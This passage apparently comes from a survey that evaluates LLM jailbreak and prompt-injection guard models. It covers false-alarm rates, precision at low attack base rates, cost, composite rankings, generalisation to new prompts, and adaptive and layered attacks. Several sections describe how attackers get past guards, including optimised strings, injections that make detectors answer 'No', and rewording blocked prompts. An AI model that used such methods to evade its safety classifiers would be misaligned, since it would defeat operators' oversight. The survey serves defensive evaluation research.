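GradSafe's bypass rates on the five single-turn attacks are within one percentage point of those in *SoK*, which suggests that both evaluations used the same threshold. But it let through 99.8% of ActorAttack attempts here, compared with 86.3% in *SoK*, and it blocked only 0.2% of OR-Bench prompts, while *SoK*'s scores imply that it blocked at least 3%. The cause of both differences is unclear, though random selection of 1,000 prompts is very unlikely to explain the OR-Bench gap.

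### When attacks are rare

A low FPR can still mean that most alarms are false, because almost all prompts are legitimate. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of prompts that are attacks. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose a guard with a true-positive rate (TPR) of 90% and an FPR of 2% receives 100,000 prompts, of which 1 in 1,000 is an attack. It catches 90 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 1,998 of the 99,900 legitimate prompts. Only 90 of its 2,088 alarms (4.3%) are correct. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they rely on a detector's apparent accuracy and overlook how rare attacks are.

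The next table shows how strongly precision depends on the base rate of malicious queries, which operators rarely know. For this reason, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of base rates. The 8% row uses the base rate that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes.

| Share of prompts that are attacks | Precision at 2% FPR | Precision at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
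| 8% | 79.6% | 98.7% |
| 1% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 4.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 8.3% |

If 1 in 1,000 prompts is an attack, the FPR would have to be about 0.09% for half the alarms to be correct. This assumes that the guard still catches 90% of attacks at that threshold, which may be unrealistic. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), prompt-injection detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks even at an FPR of 1%.

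Measuring an FPR this low also takes many harmless prompts. JBShield raised one false alarm on 1,805 harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.06%, but the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.31%. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and JBShield's average true-positive rate of 23%, precision would be about 29% at the measured FPR and 7% at the upper limit.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the kind of harmless prompt. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless cases and 38.7% of difficult ones, so its precision depends on the mix of the two. Likewise, a combined FPR on AlpacaEval and OR-Bench applies to real use only if suspicious-looking prompts make up a similar share of the traffic.

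Low precision is more acceptable if an alarm has mild consequences. In Anthropic's two-stage systems, an alarm from the first classifier only sends the exchange to a more accurate one. The same number of false alarms would do much more harm if each one blocked a user.

### Delay and memory

*SoK* measures the cost of a guard by running the target model with and without it:

$$\text{extra delay} = T_{\text{with guard}} - T_{\text{without}}, \qquad \text{extra memory} = M_{\text{with guard}} - M_{\text{without}}$$

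$T$ is the average time taken to complete a response, and $M$ is the most GPU memory in use at any point. GPUs are the processors that run most language models, and their memory limits how many models fit on one machine.

On harmless prompts, the perplexity filter, the first Llama Guard, SelfDefend and Prompt Guard added almost no delay. Most of the others added no more than about half a second. Gradient Cuff and GuardReasoner were the slowest. *SoK* describes the input version of GuardReasoner as the slowest of all in its text, but its chart of scores shows the output version as the slowest. The chart is more plausible, because the paper also finds that the output version of a guard is always slower than the input version.

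A conventional output check can start only after the target model has finished, so its running time adds to the delay. An input check can run while the target is working, or block the prompt before the target starts. On attack prompts, some input filters shortened the total response time, because a canned refusal takes less time than a full answer.

This saving can also hide the delay for legitimate users. Suppose the target takes 5 seconds to answer and a filter takes half a second, but the filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless prompts. The average response time is still 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 seconds, although everyone who gets an answer waits half a second longer. A fair test would measure delay only on prompts that the filter allows.

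The time to a complete response also doesn't fully capture the delay from output checks that don't stream, because they hold back even the first word until the whole answer has been checked. If an answer takes 10 seconds to generate and 0.1 seconds to check, the check adds only 0.1 seconds to the total, but the user sees nothing for 10.1 seconds.

In *SoK*, GuardReasoner used the most memory, while SmoothLLM, Gradient Cuff and Prompt Guard used almost none. GradSafe used more memory than several guards that are themselves language models, probably because computing gradients requires storing many intermediate results. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports memory use of 91 MB for a small detector and 26 GB for a guard that runs Vicuna-13B.

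A defence that uses little memory can still need a lot of computation. SmoothLLM needs no second model, but it can run the target up to ten extra times per prompt, according to *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*. Operators who pay for computation would care more about those runs than about peak memory.

Min and colleagues avoided the delay by running each guard on a second GPU while the target generated its answer, and every guard finished before the target did. Encryption made memory use unusually high. Llama Guard needed about 140 GiB when it ran separately and GradSafe about 110 GiB, while JBShield needed only about 5 GiB because it reuses activations the target has already computed.

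### *SoK*'s composite score

*SoK* combines its measurements into one score per defence. It takes average ASR, average bypass rate, extra delay, extra memory and FPR on OR-Bench, and converts each to a scale from 0 for the worst defence to 1 for the best:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{worst} - \text{value}}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

Prompt Guard's average ASR on Llama-3 was 16.3%. The best average was 13.5% and the worst was 30.3%, so Prompt Guard's ASR score is (30.3 − 16.3) / (30.3 − 13.5) = 0.83. The composite is the unweighted average of the five scores.

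| Defence | ASR | Bypass rate | Delay | Memory | FPR | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Llama Guard on responses | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| SelfDefend, intention-based | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| WildGuard on responses | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
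| WildGuard on prompts | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 0.45 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| SelfDefend, quoting | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity filter | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| GradSafe | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| GuardReasoner on responses | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
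| GuardReasoner on prompts | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

The composite score is a poor guide to which defence is best. SmoothLLM has the worst average ASR, yet its composite score ties with that of GuardReasoner run on responses, which has the best bypass rate and the second-best ASR. GuardReasoner run on prompts has the best ASR but comes last on the composite. Having no defence would score about 0.68, because it causes no delay, memory use or false alarms. That is higher than the scores of seven of the 13 configurations, including both versions of GuardReasoner.

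*SoK* also defines the bypass rate in a way that favours output checks. This helps put Llama Guard in second place when it checks responses, with a bypass score of 0.90, compared with 0.31 when it checks inputs.

Because the scale runs from the worst result to the best, one defence's result can change the order of the others. SmoothLLM's average ASR of 30.3% probably includes a recording error. If the correct figure were about 22.9%, Llama Guard on responses would drop from second to fourth.

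Giving security more weight changes the ranking, but how much depends on which security measure gets the weight. The next table gives security 70% and delay, memory and FPR 10% each. In the middle column, ASR and bypass rate share the 70% equally, and in the last column ASR gets all of it.

| Defence | *SoK*'s equal weights | 70% for ASR and bypass rate | 70% for ASR alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
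| Llama Guard on responses | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| SelfDefend, intention-based | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| WildGuard on responses | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gradient Cuff | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard on prompts | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GuardReasoner on responses | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| SmoothLLM | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| GuardReasoner on prompts | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Prompt Guard ranks seventh if the bypass rate counts, but ties with SelfDefend for first place if it doesn't. The tie depends heavily on Llama-3, which refuses many of the attacks that Prompt Guard lets through. If Vicuna's ASRs replace Llama-3's and the other scores stay the same, SelfDefend still scores 0.87 in the last column, but Prompt Guard falls to 0.72 and seventh place.

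An operator can avoid choosing weights by setting limits on FPR, delay and memory, then picking the defence within those limits that has the lowest ASR. Among the five configurations with the lowest FPRs on OR-Bench, GuardReasoner on responses has the lowest average ASR on Llama-3, at 14.1%. If it is too slow, the next best is WildGuard on responses, at 15.8%. If that needs too much memory, Prompt Guard follows at 16.3%. On Vicuna, however, Prompt Guard's average ASR is 34.3%, compared with 22.5% for WildGuard.

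## Unfamiliar prompts and attackers who adapt

A defence can do much worse in use than its attack success rate (ASR) on a benchmark suggests, for two reasons. If it includes a guard model, the developers may have trained that guard on the benchmark's prompts or on very similar ones. Also, the benchmark's prompts are fixed, whereas a real attacker can reword a blocked prompt and try again.

### Ten guard models on new prompts

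In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Public datasets supplied 1,300 of them: hand-written jailbreaks from two collections, plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, and ordinary conversation prompts. The other 145 were new, and most put a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security test. Each guard classified each prompt once, and accuracy was the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that it classified correctly. The study used no target model, so it has no ASRs.

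Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%, but scored only 33.8% on the new prompts. Young reports a drop of 57.2 points, although these two figures are only 51.5 points apart. The stated drop compares the 33.8% with Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the public prompts alone, which was 91.0%. The overall figure combines the two sets:

$$\frac{0.910 \times 1300 + 0.338 \times 145}{1445} = 0.853$$

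The drop in accuracy is a poor measure of how much worse a guard became at catching attacks, because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. The paper's list of sources adds up to 1,545 prompts, but its results imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts and 10 of the 145 new ones were harmless. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points.

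The published figures allow a recount of the harmful prompts alone. The table's last two columns show the results as ranges because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed. All figures are percentages.

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 90–91 | 29–36 |
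| WildGuard | 87.1 | 41.5 | 84–85 | 37–44 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 82–83 | 43–50 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 48–49 | 22–30 |
| Nemotron Safety-8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 48–49 | 19–26 |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 58–59 | 47–55 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32–34 | 24–32 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49–51 | 46–53 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21–22 | 19–27 |

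The tenth guard, a community version of the first Llama Guard, caught only 4.5% of all harmful prompts.

Qwen3Guard's drop is just as large in the recount, at 53 to 62 points. But Llama Guard 3-8B's 26-point drop almost disappears, because the guard caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Young concludes that every guard did substantially worse on new attacks. The recount supports this for the first five guards in the table, but shows small or uncertain changes for the other four.

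Young also argues that generalisation should be the main measure of a guard, and suggests Granite Guardian 3.2-5B as a possible choice because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. A small drop is not enough to recommend a guard, because one that never flagged anything would have no drop. Granite Guardian 3.3-8B caught about as many of the new attacks as 3.2-5B and classified 88.0% of harmless prompts correctly, compared with 65.7% for 3.2-5B, so it looks like the better choice.

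The same problem affects the finding that small guards can beat larger ones. Llama Guard 3-1B caught 57.6% of all harmful prompts, compared with 21.8% for the 8B version, but it also misclassified 35.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 2.7% for the 8B version. The two models may only be running at different operating points.

Two guards sometimes failed by answering the prompt instead of classifying it. Nemotron Safety did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2-5B in 11.1%. Some of these answers contained harmful text. How dangerous this is depends on the surrounding software. If the software reads only the label, the user never sees the guard's answer, but the software still needs a rule for handling a missing label.

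Young also ran five of the guards with seven different instruction templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, so the template is unlikely to explain its drop. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 points.

### Contamination, overfitting and harder prompts

There are three main explanations for a drop like Qwen3Guard's. The first is contamination, meaning the public test prompts were in the guard's training data. The second is overfitting, where the guard has learned the typical wording or format of public prompts, which new attacks may not share. The third is that the new prompts are harder to classify or have debatable labels.

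There is good evidence for the third explanation. One of the new prompts asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and another asks about the symptoms of common poisons for a toxicology exam. The study apparently counts both as harmful, although many guard policies would allow them. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely (kappa = 0.89), but that doesn't show that their policy matched any guard's. The new prompts may also be unusually difficult because they were written for this study, and Young acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to work.

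Contamination alone can't explain the results on public prompts. The ten guards' average error rate was 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories but 57% on hand-written jailbreaks that had been public since 2022 or 2023. If guards mainly did well on text they had been trained on, these widely shared jailbreaks should have been among the easiest to catch. Contamination could still have helped Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the public harmful prompts.

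Checking for contamination requires access to the training data. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports such a check on a set of safety training text for language models. The text contained 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but only two of 520 from AdvBench. Young did not have the guards' training data and says that the study can't prove contamination.

A detector can also fail on new data because the data tests a task it wasn't built for. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a Protect AI detector had a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench's requests. This may be because Protect AI built the detector to recognise prompt injections, and JailbreakBench's requests are plain questions with no attack technique in them.

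The clearest evidence for overfitting comes from *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026). Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. In the usual test, the classifier trains on part of every dataset and is scored on the rest. Fomin compared this with training on all but one dataset and scoring the classifier on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset.

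With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell from 0.996 in the usual test to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Across four models, it fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Both methods test the classifiers on the same datasets, so harder prompts can't explain the difference. One likely cause is that many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless prompts. A classifier can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from, and Fomin found that a classifier trained to identify the dataset was right 96.6% of the time. But the gap was also large on datasets that contain both kinds of prompt.

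These classifiers are much simpler than Qwen3Guard, so the size of the effect may be different for Qwen3Guard. Leaving out whole datasets is still a sensible test for any guard whose training data is known. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites an evaluation that combines this test with removing duplicate prompts and holding the false-positive rate (FPR) at a fixed low value.

### An earlier test on unfamiliar datasets

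*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, a benchmark from IBM researchers that first appeared in 2024, had already reported a similar test. After removing duplicates, the researchers trained four classifiers on one group of datasets. They then tested the classifiers on held-out prompts from that group and on a second group, not used in training, of 376 attacks and 10,327 harmless prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught, familiar datasets | Attacks caught, unfamiliar datasets |
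|---|---|---|
| Random forest (word counts) | 61.8% | 39.6% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% |
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% |

The last two rows are existing guards that were not trained for this benchmark, so "familiar" and "unfamiliar" don't apply to them. Their results help to show whether the second group of attacks was harder. Llama Guard 2 did much worse on that group and Granite Guardian did slightly better, so whether it was harder depends on the guard. Part of the fall in the first four rows could therefore come from the prompts themselves.

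DeBERTa, a small language model, caught almost as many attacks on the unfamiliar datasets as on the familiar ones, but its false alarms rose sharply. The published precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 0.4% on familiar datasets and 2.9% on unfamiliar ones. A test that used only attacks would have missed most of this drop in performance.

The researchers cautiously conclude that small classifiers can compete with much larger guards if public datasets cover the range of jailbreaks well, and that if larger guards do generalise better, the public data isn't varied enough to show it. The test was also fairly easy, because the "unfamiliar" attacks included well-known role-play jailbreaks, and the training data contained other role-play prompts.

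### Attackers who respond to the defence

Even a new set of prompts is static if the testers send it unchanged to every defence. Its ASR is at best a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker could achieve with the same number of attempts, because that attacker could send the same prompts. Even this bound can fail if the judge counts harmless responses as successes.

An adaptive attack can still succeed less often than a static set of prompts if the attack is weak or the testers stop it early. A low ASR in an adaptive test is therefore informative only if the paper states three things.

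A defence that holds up when attackers see only a refusal may fail when they know more. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers who have a defence's weights from those who see only its decisions, and attackers who can query each part of a defence separately from those who can query only the whole system.

The attacker's budget also has to be clear, including any queries or computation used to prepare the attack. McKenzie and colleagues set every pipeline to block 15% of harmless prompts, which they note is impractically high for most uses and favours the defence.

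The third is the stopping rule. Suppose testers give up on a request after 20 failed attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 14% per attempt. At that rate, another 20 attempts would include at least one success 95% of the time. Developers who test their own defence also have a reason to stop early. A paper should therefore report whether the search ended at the first success, at a fixed limit or when the testers ran out of ideas.

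### SelfDefend's adaptive tests

SelfDefend uses a second model to check each prompt while the target model answers. Wang and colleagues tested it in several adaptive settings. In their main comparison, the attacks that adjust their prompts had targeted the undefended model. In the first adaptive test, the researchers ran three of these attacks against the whole system, on four target models.

When the attacks were aimed at the defence, the average ASR rose from 11.2% to 17.4% for the version that quotes harmful text, and from 11.5% to 15.7% for the intention-based version. The largest increase was 15 points. The ASR fell in five of the 24 combinations of attack, target and version, by up to three points.

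A second test used Llama-2-7B as the target, with attacks aimed separately at the target and the detector. The two versions had performed about equally well in the static comparison, where attacks were not aimed at the detector. When they were, the quoting version's average ASR over three attacks rose from 2.3% to 19.3%, while the intention-based version's fell slightly, from 4.0% to 2.3%.

The researchers then attacked the detectors alone. Optimised strings got past SelfDefend's two detectors on 8% and 9% of requests, and past the first Llama Guard on all of them. This test did not include Llama Guard 2 or 3. In a further test, prompt injections designed to make the detectors answer "No" worked on 21% of requests against the quoting version and 17% against the intention-based one.

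These tests are much more informative than replaying stored prompts, and the paper gives limits for several attacks, such as 1,000 queries for one and 10,000 for another. But the developers mostly redirected existing attacks at SelfDefend. Someone trying to break it might design a new attack around its weaknesses, so the results are better evidence of resistance to these attacks than to adaptive attackers in general.

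### Layered guards

Developers often respond to the weaknesses of single guards by using several. Suppose one guard misses 20% of attacks and another misses 10%, and an attack has to get past both. With $M_1$ and $M_2$ for a miss by each guard:

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = \Pr(M_1) \times \Pr(M_2 \mid M_1)$$

If the guards' errors are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that the first lets through, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all attacks. If the second guard's misses are all among the first's, it misses half of the attacks that the first lets through, and together they miss 10% of all attacks, the same as the second guard alone.

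In SelfDefend's results with GPT-3.5 as the target, the quoting detector missed 26.2% of 1,000 hand-written jailbreaks and the intention-based one missed 29.7%. Both detectors missed the same prompts in 21.3% of cases, compared with the 7.8% expected if their errors were independent. This overlap is unsurprising, since both are versions of Llama-2-7B that learned from GPT-4's answers to the same prompts. On Bengali prompts, however, the shared miss rate was 47.0%, close to the 43.3% expected from independent errors. The overlap therefore has to be measured for each kind of attack.

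Adding a guard also adds false alarms. Used alone, the two detectors blocked 3.2% and 0.4% of everyday instructions. Together they blocked 3.4% when either could block a prompt.

An adaptive attacker undermines the independence assumption even if the guards' errors are independent on a benchmark. The 2% is an average over a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker chooses prompts because they get through. Once the attacker finds a disguise that the first guard misses, the second guard could miss far more than 10% of prompts that use it, especially if the two guards had similar training. An attacker can also try many prompts. If each had an independent 2% chance of getting past both guards, 50 prompts would give a 64% chance that at least one did.

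McKenzie and colleagues report that adaptive attacks broke layered guard pipelines that static attacks had not. Layers can still make attacks slower and more expensive, and they probably help most when they check different things, such as the prompt and the response. But multiplying the guards' separate miss rates is likely to underestimate how often an attack gets past all of them.

### Uses of static tests

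Static tests are still useful for catching regressions, or updates that make a guard worse, because they are repeatable and take few resources to run. Suppose an updated guard misses 30 stored prompts that the old version caught, and catches five that the old version missed. A paired test gives a p-value of about 0.00002, so the developers can be confident that the update made the guard worse on prompts like these. An adaptive attack would produce different prompts for each version, which makes small changes harder to detect.

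Static tests can also rule out weak defences. If a defence fails against prompts that weren't written to target it, as most defences in the audit by Pratap and colleagues did, there is little need for an adaptive test, which takes more work. Some real attackers just copy jailbreaks from the internet, and for them a set of public prompts is a fairly realistic test.

Fomin treats tests on unfamiliar datasets and adaptive attacks as complementary, because unfamiliar datasets measure how well a detector handles ordinary changes in its input, while adaptive attacks measure what a determined opponent can do. Developers who use a private set of prompts as the unfamiliar dataset need to replace it from time to time, because the set becomes a little more like training data each time they use the results to adjust the guard.
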